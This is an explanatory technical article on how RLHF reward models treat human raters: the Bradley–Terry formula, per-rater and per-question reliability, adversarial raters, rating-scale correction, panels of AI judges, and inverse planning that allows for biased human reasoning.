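# Modelling rater bias, expertise and hidden context in learning from human feedback

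## What does the standard model assume about raters, and where does it go wrong?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on judgments of its outputs by people called raters. Developers use it when a goal is hard to write as a rule but fairly easy to recognise, such as a helpful answer or a clear summary. Most raters are hired contractors, some are users, and sometimes another AI system stands in for a person. Raters get tired, disagree with each other, and know some subjects better than others. The mathematics that turns their judgments into a training signal mostly leaves this out and represents every rater as the same slightly noisy judge.

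Researchers increasingly try to replace the standard model's judge with a more structured model of people, one that represents who is reliable on which questions, which mistakes they predictably make, and which unrecorded factors influenced a rating. Nearly all of this work starts from one formula and changes part of it.

### From ratings to a trained system

In RLHF, raters compare an AI system's outputs, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the system then trains to score well with that network.

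Christiano, Leike and colleagues did this with simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Raters watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the clip that better fitted a short description of the task. They could also call the clips equal or decline to compare them. A neural network, the reward model, learned to give clips scores that predicted those picks, and the robot or game-playing program learned to behave in ways that scored higher. All three steps ran at the same time, so raters kept seeing new behaviour. About an hour of raters' time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to score with a hand-written rule.

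In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first trained OpenAI's language model GPT-3 on answers that people had written, then applied the same steps to it. They hired 40 contractors and trained a reward model on the contractors' rankings of outputs. The contractors preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The researchers acknowledged that the model had learned the preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and themselves.

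In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes RLHF as now one of several methods for training a language model after pretraining, alongside training on tasks with checkable answers. But he writes that most preference tuning still uses the kind of reward model described next.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Raters supply choices, and the training step needs numbers. The usual bridge between the two is a rule that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

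P(a ≻ b) = σ(β(r(a) − r(b))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Here a and b are two outputs, typically answers to the same prompt, and P(a ≻ b) is the chance that a rater prefers a to b. Their scores are r(a) and r(b), and the difference between the scores is the reward gap. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 when the gap is zero and moves towards 1 as the gap grows in favour of a. The rationality coefficient, β, sets how closely choices follow the gap. At β = 0 the rater chooses at random, and at a very large β the rater almost always picks the output with the higher score. Chess ratings work similarly, using the difference in two players' points to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

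Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty of −log σ(β(r(chosen) − r(rejected))), which shrinks as the chosen output's score rises relative to the rejected output's.

Suppose 100 raters compare a with b and 75 of them prefer a. The total penalty is lowest when the model predicts a 75% chance that a rater prefers a, and σ(t) equals 0.75 when t = ln(0.75/0.25) = ln(3), or about 1.10. So β times the fitted reward gap is about 1.10, and the gap itself is ln(3)/β, which is about 1.10 when β = 1 and 2.20 when β = 0.5. The same votes give twice the gap in the second case because a lower β assumes that raters are worse at noticing differences in reward.

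*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a simulated rater who labels a pair correctly 90% of the time. Halving β lowers that accuracy to 75%, although the difference in reward between the two outputs is still 2.20.

Votes of this kind determine the product of β and the gap, but can't determine either one separately. If we double every score and halve β, the formula predicts the same choices. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) explains this using players in a game, where a highly rational player with little at stake behaves like an erratic player with a lot at stake. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) avoids the problem by fixing the scale of the reward in advance. This is legitimate, but it is a convention about units and provides no evidence about the raters.

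In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found that earlier work usually either left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or fixed it at a value chosen by rule of thumb.

A wrong β affects training, which exponentiates the scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes an idealised version in which training multiplies the system's odds of producing a over b by e^(s × gap), where s sets how strongly the developer optimises for the scores. At s = 1, a gap of 1.10 triples the odds and a gap of 2.20 multiplies them by nine. A developer who notices the problem can lower s. If a single β governs every rating, a wrong guess about it scales all the gaps by the same factor and doesn't change the ranking of outputs, so the error is fairly minor. It is more serious when β varies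 between ratings.

### Four assumptions and how they fail

The formula assumes that raters share one reward, that one β fits all their judgments, that their errors don't systematically favour any kind of output, and that the reward model sees everything that influenced them. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) spells out the strong assumptions about people that the formula requires. Every output must have a fixed true score. Each rater must perceive that score with some private deviation and pick whichever output looks better. The difference between a rater's two deviations must be drawn independently each time from the same bell-like distribution, centred on zero, regardless of the prompt and outputs.

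The standard model assumes **one shared reward**. As Halpern and colleagues note, it treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. But if one rater wants a two-line answer to a medical question and another wants the full picture with caveats, neither has made a mistake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, also notes that reasonable people can disagree in preference data generally. The standard model can't represent such disagreement. It fits the same gap to our 75 votes out of 100 whether the whole crowd mildly prefers a, or 75 people firmly want a and 25 firmly want b. *PEBS* (2026) says that pooling raters this way produces a reward model that fits the average rater, who may correspond to nobody in the group.

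There is some direct evidence that no single set of scores can reproduce real votes. If one could, A's lead over B, B's lead over C and C's lead over A would sum to zero, as would the leads around any other loop. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) tested this on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors choose between the answers of two language models. Across 15,001 decisive votes on 32 models, 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds was in loops that no set of scores can represent, compared with about 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). The misfit is small, and the evidence for it weakens to p = 0.06 when ties count as half a win for each side. Because the votes mix many prompts and voters, it is also unclear whether differing tastes or something else produced the loops.

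A rater with two minutes per comparison may well split 50–50 between two fluent summaries of a rental contract, even if one leaves out the clause on ending the lease early. Xing distinguishes comparisons like this, which are hard because the difference is hidden, from those that are hard because the two outputs are close in value. The standard model uses one β for all comparisons, so it infers a small reward gap in both cases. For anyone worried about subtly bad outputs, that is the wrong inference to draw from the contract example.

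Figures on how often raters agree are suggestive here, though less decisive than they look. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs of summaries and about 80% on the easiest. One β could account for that, since the hard pairs may simply have smaller gaps. Agreement rose to about 95%, however, where the researchers had discussed the comparisons with each other. If discussion brought out differences that silent reading had missed, then the gaps were there all along and the raters' β had been low. (Discussion can also produce agreement by persuasion, so this isn't proof.)

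Measuring β itself requires a task where the experimenter knows the true gap. Xing used an existing dataset in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The slope corresponding to β ranged from 0.45 for the least sensitive person to 2.70 for the most sensitive, a factor of six. At the smallest difference in the experiment, those slopes correspond to being right roughly 61% and 94% of the time. Judging tilted bars is very different from judging essays, so professional raters may not vary by a similar amount, but it would be odd if they didn't vary at all.

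Unequal β can put the scores in the wrong order as well as blur them, as a small example constructed by Xing shows. Let the true scores of A, B and C be 2, 1 and 0. Raters find it hard to tell A from B or C, so only about 60% prefer A in each comparison. They can easily tell B from C, and about 88% prefer B. The majority is right in every comparison, but the standard fit, given equal numbers of each comparison, ranks B above A because B's large margin over C counts as evidence that B is very good. More votes don't help, since the fit already uses the exact percentages.

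The standard model assumes that raters' errors have no direction, so they cancel out over many ratings. Christiano and colleagues, for example, assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people sometimes press the wrong button however obvious the choice. But rater bias pushes consistently one way, as when raters are impressed by confidence and prefer an assured wrong answer to a hesitant right one. If 70 raters in 100 do this, the model fits a reward gap of 0.85 in favour of the wrong answer (at β = 1), and a million more ratings from the same population would only make that estimate more precise.

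Psychologists have documented many errors that most people make in the same direction. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses the best-known example. Told about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, most people judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, although the first can't be more probable than the second. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that scale need not dilute shared errors, because when working conditions push many raters the same way, the bias can survive pooling and enter the reward. The argument is analytical and its parameter values are illustrative, so it shows how this could happen but not how large the effect is.

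**The standard model assumes that the reward model sees everything that affects raters' choices.** But raters choosing between two weekend menus will have different favourites in July and December. The reward model receives the prompt and the menus but not the date, so it learns a blend of the two seasons' preferences that suits neither season. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences raters' choices but is missing from the model's input. By their definition, hidden context is nearly always present.

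### What the richer models add

Each of the main proposals keeps the overall shape of the formula and loosens one part.

| Model | Chance of preferring a to b | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | σ(β(r(a) − r(b))) | – |
| β varies by rater | σ(βᵢ(r(a) − r(b))) | a reliability βᵢ for each rater i |
| β varies by comparison | σ(βₐᵦ(r(a) − r(b))) | a reliability βₐᵦ for each pair of outputs or each single judgment |
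| Unrecorded variable | average over z of σ(β(r(a, z) − r(b, z))) | z, an influence missing from the data, and how often each value of z occurs |

A model of raters is misspecified when ratings do not arise in the way it assumes. All the failures above are misspecifications of the standard model, and each of the other rows in the table describes a proposal to remove one of them.

A quantity is identifiable if, under the model's assumptions, unlimited data of the given kind would determine it. In the standard model, comparisons identify the product of β and the reward gap, but neither factor by itself. To estimate β, Ghosal and colleagues gave people a known reward and asked them to judge by it. If 75% then choose correctly on a pair with a known gap of 2.20, β must be 0.5. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) likewise concludes that estimating β requires such a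 calibration reward. This approach adds the assumption that people judge by a reward they are given about as carefully as they judge by their own.

An assumption is auditable if its authors state it openly and an outsider could test it with obtainable data. Leaving β out of the formula sets it to 1 without saying so, which fails the first condition. The assumption that all raters are equally reliable is easy to state, and an outsider could test it with repeated comparisons labelled by rater, but not after a developer has pooled the ratings and removed the raters' identities.

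A richer model can do well on one of these counts and badly on another. Horter and colleagues, for instance, lower β whenever a language model classifies a rater's choice as probably the result of a cognitive bias. This avoids assuming that all ratings are equally reliable, but it assumes that the language model can distinguish a biased choice from an unusual but sincere one. Each addition in the table may likewise remove a wrong assumption about people or just move it to another part of the model.

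## How can a reward model learn which raters to trust, and on what?

Giving each rater a separate reliability only helps if the developer can estimate those reliabilities. With an answer key, the developer could count how often each rater is right, but developers mostly collect preference data on questions that don't have one. The usual solution is to estimate the raters' reliabilities and the right answers together, based on which raters agree with each other.

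### Two formulas for an unreliable rater

The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic version of this idea in 1979. Their procedure starts with a provisional answer to each question, such as the one most raters gave. It estimates how often each rater errs by comparing their answers with the provisional ones, then revises the provisional answers, giving more weight to the more accurate raters. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

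Suppose the procedure estimates that one rater is right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time, and that the stronger rater chooses b while the two weaker ones choose a. If both answers were equally likely to begin with, the stronger rater's vote multiplies the odds of b by 0.9/0.1 = 9. Each weaker vote multiplies the odds of a by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so together they multiply them by 2.25. The odds are therefore 4 to 1 in favour of b, even though most of the raters chose a. This calculation assumes that the raters' errors are independent. If the two weaker raters shared a misconception, the second vote would add little to the first.

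Dawid and Skene's raters sorted things into categories. In 2013 Xi Chen, Paul Bennett, Kevyn Collins-Thompson and Eric Horvitz published Crowd-BT, which applies a similar idea to comparisons by paid online workers. It gives rater k a probability qₖ of reporting the choice that the Bradley–Terry model generates. Otherwise the rater reports the opposite choice. With Δ for the reward gap r(a) − r(b), the formula is:

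Pₖ(a ≻ b) = qₖσ(Δ) + (1 − qₖ)σ(−Δ)

Other researchers multiply the gap by a coefficient for each rater instead:

Pₖ(a ≻ b) = σ(αₖΔ)

Here αₖ has the same role as the rationality coefficient β, except that it can be negative. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) presents both formulas. Each can represent a reliable rater (q near 1, or α above 0), one who chooses at random (q = ½, or α = 0) and one who consistently picks the worse output (q near 0, or α below 0).

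But α and q describe different patterns of mistakes. At a gap of 1.10, a rater with α = 0.5 and a rater with q = 0.77 both pick the better output about 63% of the time. At a gap of 4, the α rater does so 88% of the time and the q rater only 76%, and the q rater never exceeds 77%, however large the gap. So α suits people who struggle to see small differences but get the obvious cases right, while q suits people who slip at the same rate on easy and hard pairs. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which is equivalent to the q formula with q = 0.95 for everybody.

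The choice of formula also affects how much a careless click can distort the learned scores. If a rater picks the response scored 8 points lower, the α formula (with α = 1) adds about 8 to the loss, and training will distort other scores to reduce it. The q formula with q = 0.95 adds only about 3, because it allows for slips even on obvious pairs. Real raters presumably both miss small differences and sometimes press the wrong button.

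### Learning trust and reward together

Crowd-BT ranks a fixed list of items, but a reward model has to score outputs that nobody has rated. The system that trains on those scores then produces new outputs, so a mistake about the raters can spread. Hosseini and colleagues built TriTrust-PBRL for this setting. PBRL stands for preference-based reinforcement learning, which here means training simulated robots from comparisons of short clips. TriTrust-PBRL uses the α formula, where αₖ is called the rater's trust.

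The method fits the reward and the trust in each rater together by minimising one total penalty. Each vote adds −log σ(αₖ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))), the standard penalty with αₖ in place of β. The method needs only one extra piece of information, which is who cast each vote.

With the scores held fixed, each vote changes a rater's trust αₖ by an amount proportional to (y − p)Δ, where Δ is the score gap, p is the predicted chance that the rater prefers a, and y is 1 if the rater prefers a and 0 otherwise. If the gap is 1.10 in favour of a and αₖ is 1, then p is 75%. A vote for a raises trust by 0.25 × 1.10, or about 0.27, and a vote for b lowers it by 0.75 × 1.10, or about 0.82 (both times the learning rate). These changes balance if the rater picks a 75% of the time. If the rater picks a more often, trust rises.

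For a rater who flips a coin, the downward moves outweigh the upward ones until trust reaches zero. At zero, the model predicts a 50% chance for every pair, so the moves cancel. If the rater usually picks b, trust falls below zero. The model then treats that rater's votes as evidence for the opposite choice, so a vote for b raises the score of a.

Trust also scales each rater's effect on the reward model, so a rater whose trust is near zero barely changes the scores. In real training, the scores and trusts change together, and each step uses a small random batch of votes. The calculation above therefore describes only the direction in which trust tends to move, and Hosseini and colleagues don't claim that it must reach the value it moves toward.

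The method adds steps to keep training stable. One squeezes each rater's trust into the range from −1 to 1 and divides by the largest, so the most trusted rater always has a trust of size 1. Otherwise, the trusts could keep growing while the reward gaps shrank, or the reverse, since only their product affects the fit. The method also gives more weight to votes from raters whose trust is far from zero in either direction, but blocks that weight from feeding back into the trust updates.

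### The reversed solution

Even unlimited votes would leave something undecided here. Hosseini and colleagues prove an identifiability theorem about what the votes determine when two overlap conditions hold. First, a chain of comparisons must connect every clip to every other clip. Second, a chain of shared comparisons must connect every rater to every other rater. Two raters share a comparison if both judged the same pair of clips and the clips differ in reward. Raters with zero trust count towards neither condition.

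Shared pairs make it possible to tell a sensitive rater from an easy question. Suppose Ana would choose a over b 90% of the time and Ben 75% of the time. Inverting the logistic function gives α × Δ = 2.20 for Ana and 1.10 for Ben, where α is the trust placed in the rater and Δ is the reward gap between a and b. Δ is the same for both raters, so Ana's α is twice Ben's. If they had judged different pairs, Ana's higher value might have come from an easier pair instead.

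When the conditions hold, any two solutions that fit the votes equally well differ only by r′ = c·r + d and αₖ′ = αₖ/c, with the same nonzero c and the same d throughout. The constant d doesn't matter because it cancels in every gap. Fixing the largest trust at size 1 leaves c as either 1 or −1.

If c is −1, every score and every trust changes sign. The two minus signs cancel in the product αₖΔ, so the predicted probability of every vote stays the same. We therefore can't tell from the votes whether the three honest raters judge well and the saboteur votes backwards, or the saboteur judges well and the three honest raters vote backwards. Crowd-BT has the same problem, since reversing the scores and replacing every q with 1 − q also leaves its predictions unchanged. Someone reading a ranked list of essays might notice that it was reversed, but a robot trained on a reversed reward will learn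 to do its task as badly as possible.

In TriTrust-PBRL, the initial conditions determine which of the two solutions training reaches. All scores start at zero and all raters start with equal trust, so the first step is an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit that moves the reward in the direction most raters favour. Raters who agree with that direction then gain trust, which pushes the reward further the same way. So the method needs reliable raters to outnumber adversarial ones.

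Hosseini and colleagues tested this with simulated votes, counting a run as correct if the learned reward's correlation with the true reward was above 0.5. Each number below comes from 200 runs. The last column shows the results when the scores started out large and random.

| Simulated raters | Correct runs, scores start at zero | Correct runs, large random start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 coin-flipper | 100% | 18% |
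| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% | 62.5% |

With three reliable raters and one adversary, the zero start gave the reliable raters an average trust of about 0.84 and the adversary about −0.84. With one reliable rater and three adversaries, the method was just as consistent but wrong every time. The researchers then tried all 66 possible mixtures of ten raters. Runs were correct about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered adversaries, and close to chance when there were equal numbers of each.

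The random start does badly because the initial reward is arbitrary, and the first trust updates favour raters who happen to agree with it. The starting gaps in that column were deliberately large, typically 1.4. When they were typically 0.5, roughly as in an ordinary network, the result was still right at least 92% of the time for every mixture with a reliable majority.

Hosseini and colleagues state the reliable-majority condition, but nobody can test it using the ratings alone, because both solutions fit them equally well. Testing it would take outside information, such as a few pairs for which the better clip is already known, which the researchers suggest as future work. Most raters seem unlikely to sabotage their work, but the condition is harder to meet on questions where most people share an error, because the raters who avoid the error then look like the unreliable ones.

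### Does it produce better-behaved systems?

Hosseini and colleagues also added their method, TriTrust-PBRL, to PEBBLE, an existing algorithm that trains simulated robots from comparisons. They used four simulated raters, three with a β of 1 and one with a β of −1. On a task where a robot arm has to sweep an object into a hole, TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for a robot trained directly on the true reward. Ordinary PEBBLE's success rate stayed near zero. RIME, which looks for suspicious individual votes but doesn't track who cast them, succeeded about half as often as TriTrust-PBRL. On a running task, TriTrust-PBRL scored about 800, and no other preference-based method scored above 570.

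The gaps narrowed when a coin-flipper replaced the adversary. This makes sense because the model can reverse a consistent adversary's votes and learn from them, but it can learn nothing from a coin-flipper's. In a walking task with 500 comparisons, the score was 263 with two reliable raters and three coin-flippers, and 533 when an adversary replaced one of the coin-flippers. Three of the four matched groups showed a similar gain at small budgets, but it had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

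These results have some fairly large caveats. The raters were simulated using the same formula that the method fits, each with a fixed coefficient of 1, 0 or −1, so the experiments show how well the method works when its model of raters is correct. RIME was also used outside its intended purpose, as Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge, because it was designed to handle random errors, not a rater who consistently reverses their votes. And each rater judged pairs that no other rater saw, so the identifiability theorem doesn't apply. Fitting one rater's votes still changes the scores of clips that others judged, because the reward network is shared, but the researchers make clear that this effect of training doesn't prove that the votes determine the answer.

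The same caveat applies to the comparison of the two formulas. On the walking task, with two reliable raters, two who chose at random and one adversary, the full method held a score of about 950. A version using the q formula levelled off around 850 and later dropped to roughly 700. The α formula had an advantage because the simulated raters made mistakes in exactly the way it describes. The result might reverse with raters who err equally often on easy and hard pairs.

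### Expertise that depends on the question

A pharmacist may judge answers about drug interactions very well and answers about tax poorly. A reward model that learns one trust value per rater has to average over both. Hosseini and colleagues simulated a rater who reversed a random quarter or half of the votes, and the learned trust was near zero or slightly positive. That value is reasonable if the reversals are random, but if they all fall on one kind of question, the model makes too little use of the rater's votes on the rest.

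*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes three nested models. The simplest has one β for all raters, the next has one β per rater, and the most general has a β for each combination of rater and context.

*The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) made β a function of the rater and the pair of clips. Each simulated rater had a specialism, and β was highest for pairs inside it and fell with distance from it. PEBBLE learned from four such raters on two tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a simulated figure walk. When the algorithm chose a rater at random for each pair, the average final reward was 396 for the pole and 259 for walking. When it always chose the rater with the highest β, the averages rose to 756 and 890. The walking result is convincing, but the pole result is much less so because it rests on five runs per method,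 with a standard deviation of over 300 in each case.

Some pairs fell outside every rater's specialism because the two clips belonged to different fields. A lawyer or a doctor asked to choose between a legal answer and a medical one would have a similar problem. Daniels-Koch and Freedman tried comparing only similar clips, which avoids these pairs but often makes the comparisons uninformative. With the best rater still answering, the walking score improved to 950 and the pole task score fell to 580. Balancing similarity against how much the reward model's internal copies disagreed gave 939 for walking and 794 for the pole task.

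All of this depends on knowing what each rater is good at. Daniels-Koch and Freedman wrote the expertise functions by hand and gave the selection rule access to them, which they point out would be impossible with real people. Their results therefore show how much knowing the raters' expertise would help. They leave learning it to future work, and suggest measuring how much a rater's answers vary across similar questions, or training a second network to estimate expertise alongside the reward.

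In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (2026), Freedman, Svegliato, Wray and Russell study how to choose which rater to ask when raters differ in rationality, expertise and cost. Even when raters cost the same, the most reliable one isn't always the best choice. A rater with a very high β picks the better output every time, whether it is slightly better or far better, so their votes show which output is better but not by how much. If a less consistent rater's votes split 75–25, we can use that split to estimate the size of the difference, as long as we know that rater's β.

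Pavel Czempin, Rachel Freedman and colleagues tried to learn expertise and reward jointly in *Improving Reward Learning by Estimating Annotator Expertise* (2025). As Hosseini and colleagues describe it, their model multiplies the reward gap by βᵢ(s), the expertise of rater i in context s. It fits βᵢ(s) and a neural reward model together to a fixed set of preferences, so nobody has to supply the expertise functions. But the main version assumes that no rater is adversarial, keeps every βᵢ(s) at zero or above, and uses a trusted subset of the data to choose which training checkpoint to keep.

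If expertise can't be negative, the reversed reward no longer fits as well as the original one. The result still depends on the majority, though. If most raters voted backwards, the best fit would be a backwards reward, with the good raters' expertise set to zero.

Letting expertise vary by question also makes the estimates less certain. With one trust value per rater, the votes leave a single overall scale undetermined, but with a separate βᵢ(s) for every question, they leave a scale undetermined for each question. Suppose a lawyer and a layperson compare the same two summaries of a contract. Their votes can show that the lawyer's β on this question is twice the layperson's, but doubling both β values and halving the reward gap between the summaries would predict the same votes. Shared comparisons can therefore show who knows more about contracts than whom, but not whether everyone finds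 contracts hard.

In practice, a neural network limits this freedom by treating similar questions similarly. This may well help, but it adds an assumption about how smoothly expertise and reward vary from question to question that is harder to state or check than a list of trust values.

### Raters who use the scale differently

Two people can agree completely about which answers are good and still give them different numbers. One rarely goes below 70 out of 100, while the other uses the whole range. *PEBS* corrects for this after the reward model has finished training. It assumes that each rater turns the model's score into a personal rating along a straight line:

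rating = mⱼ × (reward model's score) + cⱼ + noise

The slope mⱼ measures how far rater j spreads ratings out, and the offset cⱼ measures how generous the rater is overall. Neither is quite the same as reliability. A rater who only uses the numbers from 45 to 55 has a shallow slope but may still be consistent.

Fitting a separate line to each rater works badly for those who gave only a few ratings, because chance has too much influence on the line. PEBS therefore pulls each estimate towards the average rater's:

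shrunk slope = ω × (rater's own slope) + (1 − ω) × (average slope), where ω = τ²/(τ² + V)

Here τ² is the true variance in slopes between raters, and V is the uncertainty in this rater's estimated slope, which falls as the rater gives more ratings. Suppose the average slope is 1, a new rater's few ratings give an estimate of 3, and V is three times τ². Then ω is 0.25 and the shrunk slope is 1.5. If the estimate were still 3 after hundreds of ratings, ω would be close to 1 and the shrunk slope close to 3. Offsets are shrunk in the same way.

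The main test used 1,394 raters from PRISM, a public dataset in which people scored language models' answers from 0 to 100. With one line for everybody, the typical error in predicting a held-out rating (the root mean square error) was 25.52 points. Fitting a separate line for each rater reduced it to 23.73, and shrinking those lines reduced it to 23.33, which is 8.58% below the error with a single line. The improvement was 7.55% when the method predicted each person's later ratings from their earlier ones, so it does not come only from fitting people's mood on the day. Age, education and politics could not replace individual data. Of the six characteristics tested, only gender had a detectable link with the offset, and it explained under 2% of the variation.

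The method made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters. *PEBS* warns that shrinkage may work poorly for people with unusual tastes, especially if they have given few ratings, and recommends using the single line until a rater has given at least five ratings.

None of this changed how often the model picked the right output from a pair. Pair accuracy was 0.6834 before and 0.6834 after. For a rater with offset c and slope m, the corrected gap between two outputs is

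(m·r(a) + c) − (m·r(b) + c) = m(r(a) − r(b))

The offset cancels, because a generous rater is generous to both outputs. The slope stays, but a positive slope can't change which of the two scores is higher. (One of the 1,394 raters ended up with a slightly negative slope, which made no difference to the measured accuracy.)

This greatly reduces what PEBS can offer RLHF in its usual form. Correcting the offset alone improved results on PRISM by 7.46%, most of the total improvement, but comparisons contain no offset. Correcting the slope alone improved them by 0.74%. The slope still affects how confident the model should be, because it multiplies the gap just as αₖ does. On held-out comparisons, the average Bradley–Terry penalty fell by 5.7%, although the median change was near zero and a minority of raters accounted for most of the gain.

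Offsets matter when developers collect scores directly and pool them across raters. If a lenient rater gives a poor answer 80 and a strict rater gives a good answer 60, a model that doesn't account for who gave each score will learn that the poor answer is better.

### The same estimators for AI judges

Developers increasingly use language models and reward models as raters, which also differ in quality. They commonly keep the most accurate raters and drop the others. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) argues against this when the aim is a well-calibrated probability and some correct answers are available.

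Li's default method gives each judge a single accuracy, like Crowd-BT's q but without a reward gap. A judge that was right on c of n test questions gets a voting weight of log((c + 1)/(n − c + 1)). A judge that was right on 70 of 100 questions gets a weight of 0.83, and one that was right on 30 gets −0.83. These two judges are equally informative, because the negative weight reverses the second judge's votes. Only a judge that is right half the time adds nothing. Li also tried Dawid and Skene's procedure, which performed similarly after a final step that adjusts the combined probabilities to match how often the panel is right.

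On RewardBench 2, a benchmark of 1,865 pairs with known better answers, Li compared a panel of all 174 available reward models with a panel of the five most accurate. After the final adjustment, the average penalty was 0.006 for the full panel and 0.013 for the top five. The difference is small, equivalent to giving the correct answer a probability of about 99.4% instead of 98.7%. The full panel also beat the top five on three other benchmarks. Without the final adjustment, dropping the weak models sometimes worked better.

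Li's proofs assume that judges err independently once the right answer is fixed, which is doubtful for models that share a base model or training data. The advantage remained, however, when Li removed near-duplicates from the same model family. The known answers also make a reliable majority unnecessary, because developers can use them to identify which judges' verdicts to reverse, even if most of the panel is wrong more often than right. But developers have far fewer known answers for the open-ended questions on which they most depend on human raters.

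## How can predictable errors of judgment be written into the model?

A trust value for each rater can't correct an error that most raters share, but some shared errors are predictable. Psychologists know that most people who hear about Linda will judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, and a model that includes this knowledge can discount that answer whoever gives it.

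The most thorough way to model predictable errors of judgment is to simulate the rater's flawed reasoning step by step. An easier way is to keep the Bradley–Terry formula and lower β wherever an error seems likely.

### Simulating a flawed planner

A person may smoke every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats every planning error as random noise will infer that this person wants to smoke. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use this example to argue that a model should explicitly represent the faults in people's planning.

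Their method, a form of inverse planning, starts with a program that chooses actions given a set of preferences, then works backwards from observed actions to the preferences that probably produced them. The program picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(α × EU), where EU is the action's expected utility, the total benefit that the program predicts from it. The number α plays the same role as β. If there are only two actions, with expected utilities x and y, the probability of picking the first is e^(αx)/(e^(αx) + e^(αy)), which equals σ(α(x − y)), the Bradley–Terry formula.

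Evans and colleagues kept this rule but changed how the planner calculates expected utility. An error in that calculation can make the planner consistently favour the worse option, whereas lowering α can only make its choices more random.

One fault they added is hyperbolic discounting, in which a planner divides the value of anything d steps away by 1 + kd, where k sets how impatient the planner is. If k is 1 and each step is a day, $110 tomorrow is worth 110/2 = $55 today, so the planner takes $100 now. But it prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because 110/32 is about 3.44 and 100/31 is about 3.23. When day 30 arrives, the planner switches and takes the $100.

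Evans and colleagues call a planner with this fault Naive if it assumes that it will value things later as it does now, and Sophisticated if it predicts that its values will change and plans around the change.

The researchers illustrate this with a small map that has a Vegetarian Cafe, a Noodle Shop and two branches of a Donut Store. Alice starts along the shortest path to the café but turns off and eats at the second Donut Store. Her route looks odd whichever she preferred, because the first branch was closer if she wanted doughnuts, and she should have kept walking if she wanted the café.

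Some made-up numbers show how Naive planning explains Alice's route. Suppose a doughnut is worth 10 to her on arrival and −7 one step later, when she regrets it, while the café is worth 0 on arrival and 10 one step later. She starts three steps from the first Donut Store, four from the second and six from the café, and her k is 1.

| Alice's position | Value of nearest doughnuts | Value of café |
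|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10/4 − 7/5 = 1.10 | 10/8 = 1.25 |
| One step from the second Donut Store | 10/2 − 7/3 = 2.67 | 10/5 = 2.00 |

At the start the café is worth more, so she heads for it. Three steps later the doughnuts are worth more, and she stops. Beth has similar preferences but is Sophisticated, so she takes a longer route to the café that avoids the second Donut Store.

Evans and colleagues infer preferences from a route by considering many possible planners, each with its own utilities, beliefs, level of noise, value of k and type (no discounting, Naive or Sophisticated). They calculate how likely each planner would be to take the observed route, then update the probability of each planner by Bayes' rule. Alice's route implies that she is either very erratic or Naive. If she is Naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, because she set off towards it, but not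 by enough to resist the doughnuts. A known bias can therefore be informative as well as misleading, since a direct walk to the café would have shown only which option she preferred.

The planner represents false beliefs as probabilities. It might start with a 90% probability that the Noodle Shop is open, evaluate its options on that basis, and update that probability on arrival. Allowing for false beliefs gives another possible explanation of Beth's route. If the Noodle Shop was closed, she may have wanted noodles, not known this, and settled for the café. This explanation suggests quite different preferences from the temptation story, and the method gives some probability to both.

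In another example, someone goes twice to the Donut Store and once to the café, by Beth's cautious route. A model without discounting infers that this person prefers doughnuts, and must treat the café trip as noise. Evans and colleagues' model gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the café.

### Do people reason about others this way?

Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same routes. In one experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew the area and saw two earlier trips that suggested she liked the café. They rated several explanations of Alice's or Beth's route. People rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth, above explanations such as wanting variety or enjoying a long walk.

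Another 71 people saw one of the two routes without background information and wrote their own explanations. With no evidence that the agent liked the café, they mostly wrote about simple preferences or false beliefs, such as not knowing about a closer Donut Store, and less often about temptation. The model also scored temptation below those explanations, because temptation produces these routes only when the utilities fall within a narrow range. This is the more impressive match, since the participants weren't choosing from a prepared list.

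The result for the three trips is much weaker. Of 50 people, 27 (54%) thought the walker preferred the café, which Evans and colleagues compare with the model's 59%. But 27 against 23 is hard to distinguish from an even split. The two figures also measure different things, because a group can split evenly even when every member feels certain.

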